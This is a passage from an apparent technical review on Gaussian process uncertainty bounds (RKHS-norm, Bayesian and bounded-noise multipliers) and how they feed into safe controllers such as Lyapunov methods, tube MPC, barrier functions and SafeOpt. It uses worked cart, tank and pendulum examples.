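Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, show why the norm measures smoothness. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference between f(x) and f(x') is at most ‖f‖ times the distance between the bumps centred at x and x'. For the squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1, that distance never exceeds |x − x'|, so if ‖f‖ ≤ B, then B is also a Lipschitz constant for f. The same argument gives |f(x)| ≤ B everywhere, even before any measurements. With B = 1, the assumption rules out the function 0.3 sin(10πx),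 whose slope reaches 9.4.

As with a Lipschitz constant, more data can only raise the estimate of the norm. The smallest norm of any function that passes exactly through the two measurements in the example is 0.40, so the data are compatible with both B = 1 and B = 100. The engineer has to justify B from knowledge of the plant, and the guarantee no longer holds if B is smaller than the true norm.

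### How the norm produces a bound

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, μ(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …, with weights that depend on x but not on y. At x = 0.5 in the example, both weights are 0.546. Substituting yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ splits the error into two parts, as Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, do:

f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − w₁f(x₁) − w₂f(x₂) − …] − [w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + …].

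The first bracket is the error that would remain if the measurements were perfect. It comes from the gaps between the data points, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to at most Bσ(x). Without noise, the guarantee would therefore hold with certainty for β = B. The second bracket is the error caused by measurement noise, and the theorems that follow differ mainly in how they handle it.

### Three formulas for the confidence multiplier

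The first such theorem came from the study of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action, receives a noisy reward and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, GP-UCB, always picks the action with the highest plausible reward, μ(x) + βσ(x). They wanted to show that the learner's average loss vanishes over time, and for this purpose a β that is a hundred times too large does little harm. In the form that Chowdhury and Gopalan quote, their multiplier at round t is

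β = √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)),

and it requires noise with a known upper limit.

The quantity γ is the maximum information gain. The information gain of a set of measurements says how much they reduce the uncertainty about f, and for a GP it equals

½ ln det(I + K/λ).

In the example, the information gain is 4.39. A single measurement would give 2.31, and measuring twice at the same point would give only 2.65, since the second reading mostly repeats the first. Two measurements very far apart would give 4.62. γ is the largest gain that any choice of points could produce. It is in the formula because each informative measurement adds another way for noise to distort the model. For the squared exponential kernel, γ grows slowly, in proportion to a power of ln t whose exponent depends on the number of inputs.

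Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced this multiplier with a much smaller one,

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The theorem allows any sub-Gaussian noise, meaning its extremes are no more likely than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. The paper points out that the GP prior is only an aid to designing the algorithm, since f is a fixed function and the real noise need not be Gaussian. However, the theorem requires the λ in the GP formulas to be at least 1, however small the true noise variance is. It also still contains γ, a maximum over all data sets the learner might have collected.

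A control engineer usually has the data already. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, used this fact to replace the maximum with a term that anyone can compute from the actual measured points. In the corrected form that Fiedler and co-authors printed in 2024, and for λ up to 1, the multiplier is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

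The determinant term is exactly twice the information gain of the data at hand. The same formula, which also holds for larger λ, follows from results in a doctoral thesis that predates both papers, Abbasi-Yadkori's *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems* (2013). According to Fiedler and colleagues, machine learning researchers rarely used the formula and recently rediscovered it.

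### The multiplier in the example

Let B = 1, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. Then R/√λ = 1, the logarithm of the determinant is 8.78, and 2 ln(1/δ) is 9.21, so

β = 1 + √(8.78 + 9.21) = 5.24.

For the same data, the formula of Srinivas and colleagues gives about 500. This is a hundred times larger, which makes the bound useful only for theory, while an engineer might be able to use the smaller one.

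Even so, 5.24 standard deviations at x = 0.5 come to 1.00. This guarantees that f(0.5) lies between −0.67 and 1.33, but the norm bound alone already places it between −1 and 1, so the two measurements only raise the lower limit. At x = 3 the error bound is 5.17, which is looser than the norm bound gives without any data. An engineer who used two standard deviations would get an error bound of 0.38 at x = 0.5 and a far more useful controller, but no theorem would support that bound.

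Fiedler and colleagues report that control researchers commonly set β to a constant chosen ad hoc, and that doing so removes all safety guarantees based on the theorems. Nobody knows how to derive such a constant from the properties of a real plant, whereas B, R and δ each have a clear meaning. A constant also leaves out the growth of β as data accumulate.

β grows slowly as measurements are added. One measurement at a point gives σ = 0.10 and β = 4.72, so the error bound there is 0.47. A hundred measurements at the same point give σ = 0.01 and β = 5.29, so the bound shrinks to 0.05. Nearby measurements help almost as much as repeated ones. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* derives a limit on σ at x from the number of measurements within a given distance of x. In the example, ten measurements within 0.1 of a point are enough to keep σ there below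 0.105, wherever the other measurements are.

The multiplier β also grows slowly as the failure probability δ shrinks, because δ appears inside a logarithm under a square root. β is 7.03 when δ is one in a million and 8.09 when δ is one in a billion. Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion widens the bound by only 54 percent. Showing the same thing by testing would take far more effort. However, δ covers only bad luck with the noise, while the bound also depends on B being right, and no engineer can be that sure of B.

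The noise parameter λ offers another way to tighten the bound. The theorem does not require it to match the true noise variance, so the engineer may tune it, provided they do so before looking at the measured values. Leaving the true noise unchanged, the example gives:

| λ | σ at x = 0.5 | β | Bound at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 5.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 2.17 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.32 | 0.84 |

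A value of β therefore means little without its λ. Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier, which requires λ to be at least 1, is only 1.35 here, but it multiplies a much larger standard deviation and gives a bound of 0.86.

Simulations suggest that the computable bounds are still cautious. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions from a known RKHS and drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements for each. With the squared exponential kernel, β averaged 4.20 for a failure probability of 0.1 and 4.88 for 0.0001. The true function stayed within the bound in every run, although a failure probability of 0.1 would have allowed it to leave in a tenth of runs. The researchers warn that such tests can make a bound look better than it is, because any method of generating test functions favours certain shapes, and the theorem has to hold for all shapes.

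### Treating the plant as a random draw

In *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) assume that f is a draw from the GP prior and that the noise is Gaussian, which lets them avoid the RKHS norm. The Bayesian interval is then correct at each point, and the remaining step is to make it hold at all points simultaneously.

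Their proof places a fine grid over the region. At any one grid point, the chance that the error exceeds c standard deviations is at most e^(−c²/2). With M grid points, the chance that this happens at any of them is at most M times as large. Setting that product equal to δ gives

c = √(2 ln(M/δ)).

Between grid points, f, μ and σ can change only a little, and a small remainder term in the error bound covers these changes. Computing this term requires a Lipschitz constant for f, which the engineer can take from a simple physical model or derive from the prior.

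For the interval from 0 to 3, a grid spacing of 0.00001 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier c is 5.87 and the remainder is 0.05, so the bound at x = 0.5 is 1.17. This bound is no tighter than the RKHS bound in this small example. It is useful because its quantities are all easy to compute.

Lederer and colleagues object that the RKHS of a smooth kernel is a very small space. For the squared exponential kernel, it contains only analytic functions, whose values on any short interval determine them everywhere. The criticism is fair, since dry friction, for instance, has a jump that no such function can reproduce. But the Bayesian assumption doesn't admit friction either, because functions drawn from the Gaussian process prior with this kernel are also smooth. With probability one, these functions have an infinite RKHS norm, so they don't satisfy the RKHS assumption.

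The deeper disagreement is about what the probability refers to. For Lederer and colleagues, δ covers both the noise and the random draw of the plant from the prior, so the guarantee is an average over the plants that the prior describes. Fiedler and colleagues reply that robust control needs a statement about one fixed, unknown function. Which reading suits an application depends on where the prior comes from. If a manufacturer of insulin pumps has fitted the prior to thousands of patients, an average over patients is meaningful, though perhaps not for a patient with an unusual metabolism. If an engineer picked the kernel for a single robot because it was the default, there is no population to average over.

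### Bounds for noise with a limit

Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, but Reed and colleagues observe that noise in real measurements is often limited, because filters reject outliers and a machine can move only a finite distance in one time step. If the limit is known, the error bound can be certain rather than probabilistic.

Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, limit the noise energy, which in the simplest case is the sum of the squared noise values. They then look for the largest value that f(x) could have, given that ‖f‖ ≤ B, that the energy is at most some number E, and that f plus the noise reproduces the data exactly. The search runs over infinitely many functions, but they prove that its answer has the familiar form μ(x) + βσ(x), with

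β² = B² + E/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

Any positive λ gives a valid bound, and the λ that minimizes the upper limit gives the exact worst case. The best λ can depend on x.

If neither measurement in the example is off by more than 0.1, the energy is at most 0.02. With λ = 0.01, β is √(1 + 2 − 0.16) = 1.68, and the bound at x = 0.5 is 0.32. Optimizing λ shows that f(0.5) lies between 0.05 and 0.59, and no method could give a narrower interval under the same assumptions.

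Among these multipliers, the measured values appear only in the last term of β². Fitting the data uses up some of the norm that the assumption allows, so the function can deviate less from the prediction elsewhere. If β² is negative, no function and noise within the stated limits could have produced the data, so an assumption is false.

The values 1.68 and 5.24 are not directly comparable, because Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 exceeds an energy of 0.02 in about 37 percent of such data sets. A limit that holds 99 percent of the time is 0.092, which raises β to 3.17 and the bound to 0.61. The total energy also grows with every measurement, so this approach becomes less attractive as data accumulate. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, by contrast, holds at all times simultaneously, even if the learner chooses each new measurement based on earlier ones, and this accounts for some of its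 extra width.

Other work assumes a limit on each noise value separately. In one test in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021), with noise of up to 5 and data on a grid, the optimal upper and lower bounds were 20 apart on average, while those from a GP formula were 1,090 apart. Overestimating both the norm and the noise by a factor of two increased these distances to 42 and 2,690.

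Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, bring both kinds of limit under one theorem and extend it to functions with several outputs. Their example is a quadrotor in wind that blows harder horizontally than vertically. Probabilistic bounds usually assume that noise averages to zero and that past noise does not help predict the next value. A steady wind violates these assumptions, but the new theorem requires only a limit on the wind's strength. Computing the exact bound with a general-purpose solver took under a second for 100 data points and about five minutes for 1,000. A controller can stop the optimization early because every intermediate result is a valid but looser bound.

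### Separating the noise from the gaps

The probabilistic bounds have also improved. The βσ formulas multiply all of σ(x) by a factor needed only for the noise, even though σ(x) is large far from the data because there are no measurements there, rather than because the measurements are noisy.

In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) bound the two brackets of the error separately. The gaps contribute at most B times a quantity slightly smaller than σ(x), and a larger factor applies only to the noise that affects the model's prediction at x. A grid argument like that of Lederer and colleagues makes the result uniform, but f remains a fixed function. In the example, with λ = 0.01 and the interval from 0 to 3, the bound falls from 1.00 to about 0.67 at x = 0.5, and from 5.17 to about 1.13 at x = 3.

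In their own simulations, with up to 1,000 data points and three input dimensions, the new bound was tighter than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting they compared. A lesser-known bound from the 2021 paper by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, which also separates the noise, was up to 7.5 percent tighter when data were scarce. It loses this advantage as data accumulate because its noise factor grows with the square root of the number of data points.

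The separation is easy to get wrong. Reed and colleagues had already combined it with a standard inequality for bounded noise, but their probabilistic bound holds at only one point at a time. They extend it to a region by taking the largest pointwise bound in the region. This value is at least as large as the bound at each point, but that does not ensure that it holds at all points simultaneously, so Teutsch and colleagues class it as non-uniform. Reed and colleagues' deterministic bound does not have this problem.

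Teutsch and colleagues also cover noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian. For sub-exponential noise, whose extremes are more common but still fade exponentially, the factor grows roughly with a logarithm instead of its square root. If the engineer knows only the variance, the factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points, which would make it about 17,000 instead of 6.4 on the example's grid. They suggest giving up uniformity in that case, or discarding extreme measurements, which requires a known limit on the size of f. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives new GP-UCB multipliers for bandit problems from inequalities that do not need sub-Gaussian noise.

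The table lists the bounds for the two-point example, with B = 1 and, for the probabilistic bounds, δ = 0.01. Each number is half the width of the interval that contains f(x).

| Bound | Condition on the noise | At x = 0.5 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound alone, without data | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two standard deviations | No theorem for a fixed f | 0.38 | 1.97 |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Never above 0.1 | About 100 | About 500 |
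| Chowdhury and Gopalan, λ = 1 | Sub-Gaussian | 0.86 | 1.35 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, λ = 0.01 | Sub-Gaussian | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Lederer and colleagues, f random | Gaussian | 1.17 | 5.84 |
| Teutsch and colleagues, λ = 0.01 | Sub-Gaussian | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| Lahr and colleagues, best λ | Squares sum to at most 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

Two data points are too few to rank the methods in general, but they show that the choice of theorem can matter as much as the data. They also show that two standard deviations is not unreasonably small near measurements. At x = 0.5, it exceeds the exact worst case for bounded noise.

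### Why not another Bayesian model?

Many models report an uncertainty with each prediction, but the GP differs in having an exact, closed-form posterior. Given the kernel and the noise variance, the formulas for μ and σ fully determine the prediction and its uncertainty, so a proof can work with them directly.

Bayesian linear regression shares this property. It writes f(x) as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions and puts a Gaussian prior on the weights, which makes it a GP with a particular kernel. It has finitely many basis functions and cannot represent anything outside their span, whereas a kernel such as the squared exponential corresponds to infinitely many. Chowdhury and Gopalan describe GP models as this infinite extension of the linear case. The connection explains how a thesis about linearly parametrized control could contain one of the best GP bounds.

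A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on its weights instead. The output depends nonlinearly on those weights, so the posterior has no closed form, and practitioners approximate it by sampling or by fitting a simpler distribution. The spread of the approximate posterior may be a useful warning sign, but turning it into an error bound would require bounding the approximation error and connecting the posterior to one fixed plant.

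An error bound can still hold when the GP is approximate. Fiedler and colleagues note that their theorem also covers GPs that use only part of the data, as long as the kernel stays fixed, and that an engineer can widen the bound to account for any approximation error with a known limit. Even for an exact GP, the bound depends on the kernel. Control engineers often choose the length-scale and similar kernel settings by fitting them to the same data, and the theorems do not directly cover a kernel chosen this way.

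The frequentist theorems rely on two properties of μ and σ and do not use the GP's probabilities. The mean μ is linear in the measurements, so noise enters the error as a weighted sum, and σ(x) measures how far the data leave f(x) undetermined for a function of limited norm. Kernel ridge regression, which has no prior, produces the same μ by choosing the function that best balances a close fit against a small RKHS norm. A GP's error is therefore provably bounded for one particular machine because of the limit on the norm, not because of the Bayesian interpretation.

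## How does an error bound become a safe controller?

To turn a bound on a model's error into a safety guarantee for the closed loop, an engineer takes a condition that makes the loop safe, assumes the worst error the bound allows, and looks for commands that still satisfy the condition. The cart example illustrates this with a state that is a single number.

### The cart with a learned model

Suppose that the cart's error e depends only on its position x, in metres, and has an RKHS norm of at most 0.3 for the squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1. The engineer trains a GP on measurements of e and builds its prediction into the controller, u = −0.5x − μ(x). The prediction cancels part of the error, so the closed loop becomes

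next state = 0.5x + [e(x) − μ(x)].

With probability at least 1 − δ, the size of the bracket is at most βσ(x) at every position. The interval |x| ≤ c is then invariant if

0.5|x| + βσ(x) ≤ c for every x in the interval.

Before the first measurement, the norm guarantees only that |e| ≤ 0.3. As in the earlier example, this bound is too loose to certify any interval between the walls at 0.5. The table gives the smallest interval that can be certified after some measurements, using Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier with δ = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and sensor noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre.

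| Measurements of e | β | Smallest invariant interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | \|x\| ≤ 0.60 |
| One at x = 0 | 0.41 | \|x\| ≤ 0.37 |
| One each at −0.3, 0 and 0.3 | 0.42 | \|x\| ≤ 0.18 |
| Ten each at −0.3, 0 and 0.3 | 0.43 | \|x\| ≤ 0.06 |

The smallest interval limits how far from the middle the cart can end up, but the engineer also needs to know where it may start. After the single measurement at x = 0, the error bound at the walls is 0.22, so a cart at 0.5 moves to at most 0.25 + 0.22 = 0.47. The whole track between the walls is therefore invariant. Without data, the engineer could not certify any part of it. For more complicated plants, enlarging the set of safe starting states is usually the main difficulty.

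### Lyapunov level sets

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply the same test to plants with several states. They measure progress with a Lyapunov function v, which has to fall at every step. Let μ(x, u) now stand for the whole predicted next state, physics formula included. If v has Lipschitz constant Lᵥ, an error of βσ in the next state changes v by at most Lᵥβσ. The function v therefore falls even in the worst case if

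v(μ(x, π(x))) + Lᵥβσ(x, π(x)) < v(x).

A computer cannot check this at infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and requires an extra margin to cover the states in between. For the cart with u = −0.5x and v = |x|, if the grid points are 2 centimetres apart, v must fall by about 3 centimetres more. The algorithm then finds the largest c for which the stricter inequality holds at every grid point with v(x) ≤ c. The set of all states with v(x) ≤ c is a region of attraction, meaning that a loop that starts there stays there and converges to the target. Very close to the target, v is almost zero and no worst-case estimate can show a decrease, so the method relies on an initial policy that the engineer already knows to be stable there.

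The next step is safe exploration, which means gathering data in unfamiliar states without entering any from which the plant might not recover. Inside the certified region, the learner may try any command whose worst-case next state still satisfies v ≤ c. The command does not have to bring the plant closer to the target, because the current policy can do that afterwards. For instance, after its first measurement, a cart within 0.3 of the middle may aim for 0.3 to measure the error there, since the worst case takes it only to 0.47. The algorithm picks the permitted pair of state and command with the widest confidence interval. The new measurement tightens the bound, which enlarges the region and allows more experiments.

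*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) did this earlier for a fixed policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues also improve the policy. They prove that an idealised version of their algorithm needs only finitely many measurements to certify as much as an oracle could. The oracle starts from the same safe set and knows, to within a small tolerance, how v changes at every state it has certified.

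Their experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod kept upright by a motor too weak to lift it back once it leans too far. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

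However, the researchers found the theoretical multiplier too conservative and fixed β at 2. This makes the guarantee pointwise, so the theorem does not cover the experiment. The grid is another limitation because, with 100 points per axis, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 grid points and a plant with six needs a trillion.

### Planning ahead

At each time step, model predictive control (MPC) computes a sequence of commands for the next T steps, applies only the first, measures the new state and plans again, so it does not need a policy for every state in advance. To make this safe with a learned model, the planner replaces the predicted trajectory with a tube, a sequence of sets R₀, R₁, …, R_T. R₀ contains only the current state, and each later set must contain every state that the plant could reach from the previous set if the model's error stays within its bound.

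Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, accept a plan only if

R₁, …, R_T₋₁ lie within the constraints, and R_T lies within X_safe.

X_safe is a region in which a backup controller is known to keep the plant safe forever, and every accepted plan ends there. If the optimiser finds no acceptable plan at the next time step, the controller follows the old plan into X_safe and then hands over to the backup. By induction, the plant stays safe for its entire operating time with probability at least 1 − δ. Many MPC schemes with probabilistic constraints guarantee only that each single step is safe with that probability.

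### Why predicting several steps is hard

The GP gives a Gaussian distribution for the next state when the current state is known exactly. At the second step, the input is this predicted state, which is uncertain. Passing a Gaussian through a nonlinear function does not produce another Gaussian. For example, if x is Gaussian with mean zero, x² is not Gaussian because it is never negative. The GP's mean is nonlinear and its standard deviation varies with the input, so the exact distribution of the second state has no simple formula.

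Common methods approximate this distribution by a Gaussian. Some linearise the model around the predicted state, and others use moment matching, which computes the mean and variance of the true distribution and ignores its shape. The Gaussian is convenient, but its tails can be too thin, and safety depends on the tails. Koller and colleagues point out that controllers using such approximations usually leave the approximation error out of their constraints, so they have no safety guarantee.

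A further mistake is to treat the model errors at successive steps as independent. If the model is wrong by the same unknown amount at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors add up, the total error after 16 steps has a standard deviation of 1.6, whereas treating the errors as independent gives 0.4.

Koller and colleagues avoid distributions altogether and propagate ellipsoids. They linearise the physics formula at the centre of the current ellipsoid, which turns it into another ellipsoid, and then enlarge the result to cover every source of error. For each state variable, the enlargement is

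βσ + L_g·r + L_∇h·r²/2,

where σ is the GP's standard deviation at the centre and r is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the ellipsoid. The second term covers how much the unknown error can vary inside the ellipsoid, through its Lipschitz constant L_g. The third covers the error of linearising the physics formula, whose slope has Lipschitz constant L_∇h.

For the cart, an ellipsoid is just an interval, and its physics formula x + u is already linear. Let βσ stay at 0.12. If the planner fixes all its commands in advance, the half-width r grows by the rule

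next r = r + 0.3r + 0.12,

and reaches 0.74 metres after four steps. The remedy is to plan with feedback, by letting each future command correct half of the deviation from the centre. The first r in the rule becomes 0.5r, and the half-width after four steps is only 0.35.

### What the ellipsoids achieved

In one experiment, Koller and colleagues explored the dynamics of a simulated inverted pendulum, starting with 25 measurements from inside the safe region. With a planning horizon of one step, the learner could go only one step outside that region and soon stopped gaining new information. It gathered the most information with a horizon of four steps. With five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the safe region, so the planner had to choose more cautious actions.

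Another experiment used a cart that balances a pole while moving along a rail. The goal was at 2.6 metres and the rail ended at 3 metres. The learner started with no data and practised for eight episodes of 50 steps each. The researchers repeated this six times and compared their method with a GP controller that approximates the uncertainty with Gaussians and has no backup plan.

| Planning horizon for performance | Crashes, Gaussian approximation | Crashes, ellipsoids with backup |
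|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% |

The Gaussian controller crashed at the short horizon because it did not account for the later consequences of its actions. At the longest horizon, its optimiser often found no solution, and it had no backup plan for those cases. The difference in crashes therefore comes partly from the backup plan, not only from the ellipsoids.

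The safe controller also used a Gaussian approximation, but only to estimate performance. It planned two trajectories with the same first command, a long approximate one towards the goal and a rigorous two-step one back to safety. An error in the approximation could then make the cart slow but not unsafe. At the 15-step horizon, the safe controller performed only slightly worse, with a final score of 163 against 153 for the Gaussian controller in the runs where it did not fail (lower is better). At 5 steps, the safe controller's score was above 1,000.

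These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look. The researchers again set β to 2. They also computed the backup controller from the true equations of the simulated plant, which an engineer with a real machine would not have. By the same reasoning as for test miles, 48 runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6 percent.

### Ellipsoids or samples

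The ellipsoids are larger than necessary because they allow the error to take its worst value separately at every step. The plant has only one error function, so if the cart passes the same position twice, it meets the same error both times. The ellipsoids also include trajectories on which the error pushes it left the first time and right the second. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) finds that the GP bounds used in such robust methods are often hard to obtain or too large for practical use.

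The alternative is to draw many complete functions from the GP posterior and simulate the plant with each. Every simulated trajectory then uses one consistent error function. A finite number of samples normally explores only part of what is possible, so this does not give a guarantee by itself. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, supply the missing theorem. Let p be a lower limit on the probability that a single sample lies within ε of the true function everywhere. Then

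N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p)

samples are enough to include at least one such function with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, this means 104 samples if p is 0.05 and 5,296 if p is 0.001. The value of p depends on the kernel, on the data and on the bound for the RKHS norm, and it falls steeply as ε shrinks. The theorem treats the plant as fixed. Samples from the GP almost surely have infinite norm, as noted above, but this does no harm because they only have to come close to the true function.

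Nobody knows which sample is the close one, so the plan must be safe for all of them. Around each simulated state the planner adds a ball with radius proportional to

(ε + w)(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹),

where w now stands for the largest possible disturbance, k is the number of steps ahead and L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. This is the compounding formula for multi-step errors again, but it now applies only to the small remainder ε instead of the full model error.

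Prajapat and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated car in an emergency lane change. The GP learned the steering behavior from 45 noise-free data points. The ellipsoids grew exponentially, and after 14 steps they were too large for the computation to continue. With 20 million samples, the sampled sets covered the whole maneuver of 51 steps, about three seconds, and were narrow enough to show that the car stayed on the track.

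Twenty million samples are far too many to simulate in a moving car, but some problems need fewer. For a simulated pendulum with 36 data points, 70 samples were enough for a stated confidence of 99.9 percent, which implies that the probability p of a sample being close to the truth was roughly one in ten. Even so, one iteration of the optimiser took 105 milliseconds on a graphics card, seven times as long as the pendulum's time step. The researchers also estimated p by simulation, so the figure of 70 is less rigorously supported than the theorem.

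When the controller replans, a new measurement may have shown that some samples were wrong, and a plan that satisfies all the samples, including the wrong ones, may no longer exist. Prajapat and colleagues discard a sample when its new predictions differ too much from its old ones. They prove that this never removes the sample close to the truth, and that a feasible plan then always exists if there was one at the start.

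Vignola and colleagues' reinforcement learning method tests each policy on sampled versions of the plant and relies on a similar theorem. They draw the samples once from the prior and clip them to the current error bound as data arrive. In simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole, the policies stayed within the cost limit throughout training, whereas policies that satisfied the limit only for the GP's mean violated it on both tasks. A neural-network version of the method, which has no proof, also kept a remote-controlled race car safe during learning.

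### Control barrier functions

A tube requires the planner to look many steps ahead. A control barrier function needs only the current moment. It is a function ψ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The controller must choose commands for which

dψ/dt ≥ −αψ,

where α is a positive number. Far from the boundary, ψ may fall quickly. On the boundary it may not fall at all. If ψ always falls as fast as the rule allows, it decays exponentially and never reaches zero, so the plant never leaves the safe set. A safety filter can enforce the rule by passing on the nominal command if it satisfies the condition and otherwise applying the nearest command that does.

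Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, study what happens when a GP has to learn the dynamics in this condition. Consider a tank that must not run dry. Let x be the liquid's height above the minimum level and u the pump setting, with

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f is the unknown natural change in the level, and g is the unknown effect of the pump. With ψ = x, the condition is f(x) + g(x)u ≥ −αx. Replacing both functions by their worst cases under the error bound gives, for positive u,

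μ_f − β_fσ_f + (μ_g − β_gσ_g)u ≥ −αx.

Suppose that the level has reached the minimum, so x = 0. The GP predicts a natural change of −0.1 with an error of at most 0.1, and a pump effect of 1. If the error bound on the pump effect is 0.6, the condition becomes 0.4u ≥ 0.2, and the pump must run at 0.5 or more. If the error bound is 0.9, the pump must run at 2. At 1.0 or above, no setting works, because the model cannot rule out that the pump does nothing or even drains the tank. A safe command is therefore sure to exist only if

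μ_g / (β_gσ_g) > 1.

Two earlier papers, *Learning Piecewise Residuals of Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Switching Systems* (2024) and *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024), showed when such a condition has a solution. They explain that a large GP standard deviation shrinks the set of commands the controller can choose from, possibly to nothing. To prevent this, Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues use a controller that monitors the ratio and collects new data when the ratio comes close to 1.

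Measurements of the level taken while the pump is off contain no information about what the pump does, so when the controller needs data, it increases the command in a direction known to be safe. The researchers calculate how large the command must be for the ratio to rise. This size is always finite, whereas some earlier schemes could require arbitrarily large commands. They also prove that updates cannot follow each other infinitely fast, and they add a margin for the time a digital controller needs between measurements.

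Like the bound of Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, the guarantee treats the unknown functions as random draws from the GP prior. It also requires noise-free measurements of the state and a pump effect that is positive everywhere. The experiments are simulations of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front.

### SafeOpt

Often an engineer already has a working controller and only wants better settings for it. SafeOpt is an algorithm that tunes these settings on the real machine without trying any unsafe ones. The 2021 survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* describes it as the first algorithm of its type, published in 2015 and followed by many variants. Its GP models the performance J(a) that the machine achieves with settings a, rather than the plant's dynamics, and each data point is the score of a complete trial. The engineer specifies the lowest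 acceptable performance, J_min.

From the GP, the algorithm computes a lower bound low(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a) and an upper bound high(a) = μ(a) + βσ(a). It then forms three sets:

- The safe set contains every a with low(a) ≥ J_min.
- The maximisers are the safe settings that might be the best, meaning that high(a) is at least as large as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
- The expanders are the safe settings whose trial might prove further settings safe. In the original version, a is an expander if high(a) − L|a − a'| ≥ J_min for some a' outside the safe set, where L is a Lipschitz constant for J.

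SafeOpt tries whichever maximiser or expander has the widest gap between its bounds, updates the GP and repeats. Suppose an engineer is tuning a single gain, with J_min = 0 and L = 1.

| Gain | Lower bound | Upper bound | Safe | Maximiser | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | −0.4 | 1.6 | No | – | – |
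| 5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | No | – | – |

Gains 4 and 5 have the highest upper bounds, so an ordinary optimiser would try them first. SafeOpt rules them out because they might be unsafe. Gain 1 is safe, but there is no point in trying it because it cannot beat gain 2. Gain 3 is an expander because its performance might be as high as 1.2, and the performance of gain 4 would then be at least 0.2. Gain 3 also has the widest interval, so SafeOpt tries it next. If the trial narrows gain 3's bounds to between 1.05 and 1.15, gain 4 becomes safe to try. If the bounds narrow to between 0.5 and 0.6, gain 4 remains ruled out and gain 2 is the best of the known safe settings.

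*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied a modified version of the algorithm, which needs no Lipschitz constant, to a quadrotor's controller. To test whether a setting is an expander, this version adds an imaginary measurement at the upper bound to the GP and checks whether any new setting would become safe. In one run shown in the paper, the algorithm started with settings known to be safe and enlarged the safe set over 13 trials. Some settings that still looked promising after 5 trials dropped out once it had found better ones. The experiments again used β = 2, and later tests showed that such choices can lead to unsafe trials.

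Variants change the order of the steps or the kind of limit. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) expands the safe set as far as it can, then looks for the best setting. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) handles machines that change over time by subtracting an extra margin when it looks for expanders.

SafeOpt does not require a model of the dynamics or multi-step predictions, but what it learns applies only to the task it was tuned on, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the machine must return to its starting state after every trial. SafeOpt can also miss the best setting. If gain 4 were unsafe and gain 5 excellent, the algorithm would probably never try gain 5, because it can get there only through settings it has proved safe. The optimality theorem of Vignola and colleagues has the same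 restriction. It covers only policies connected to the initial ones by a continuous path of safe policies.

### What the learner needs before it starts

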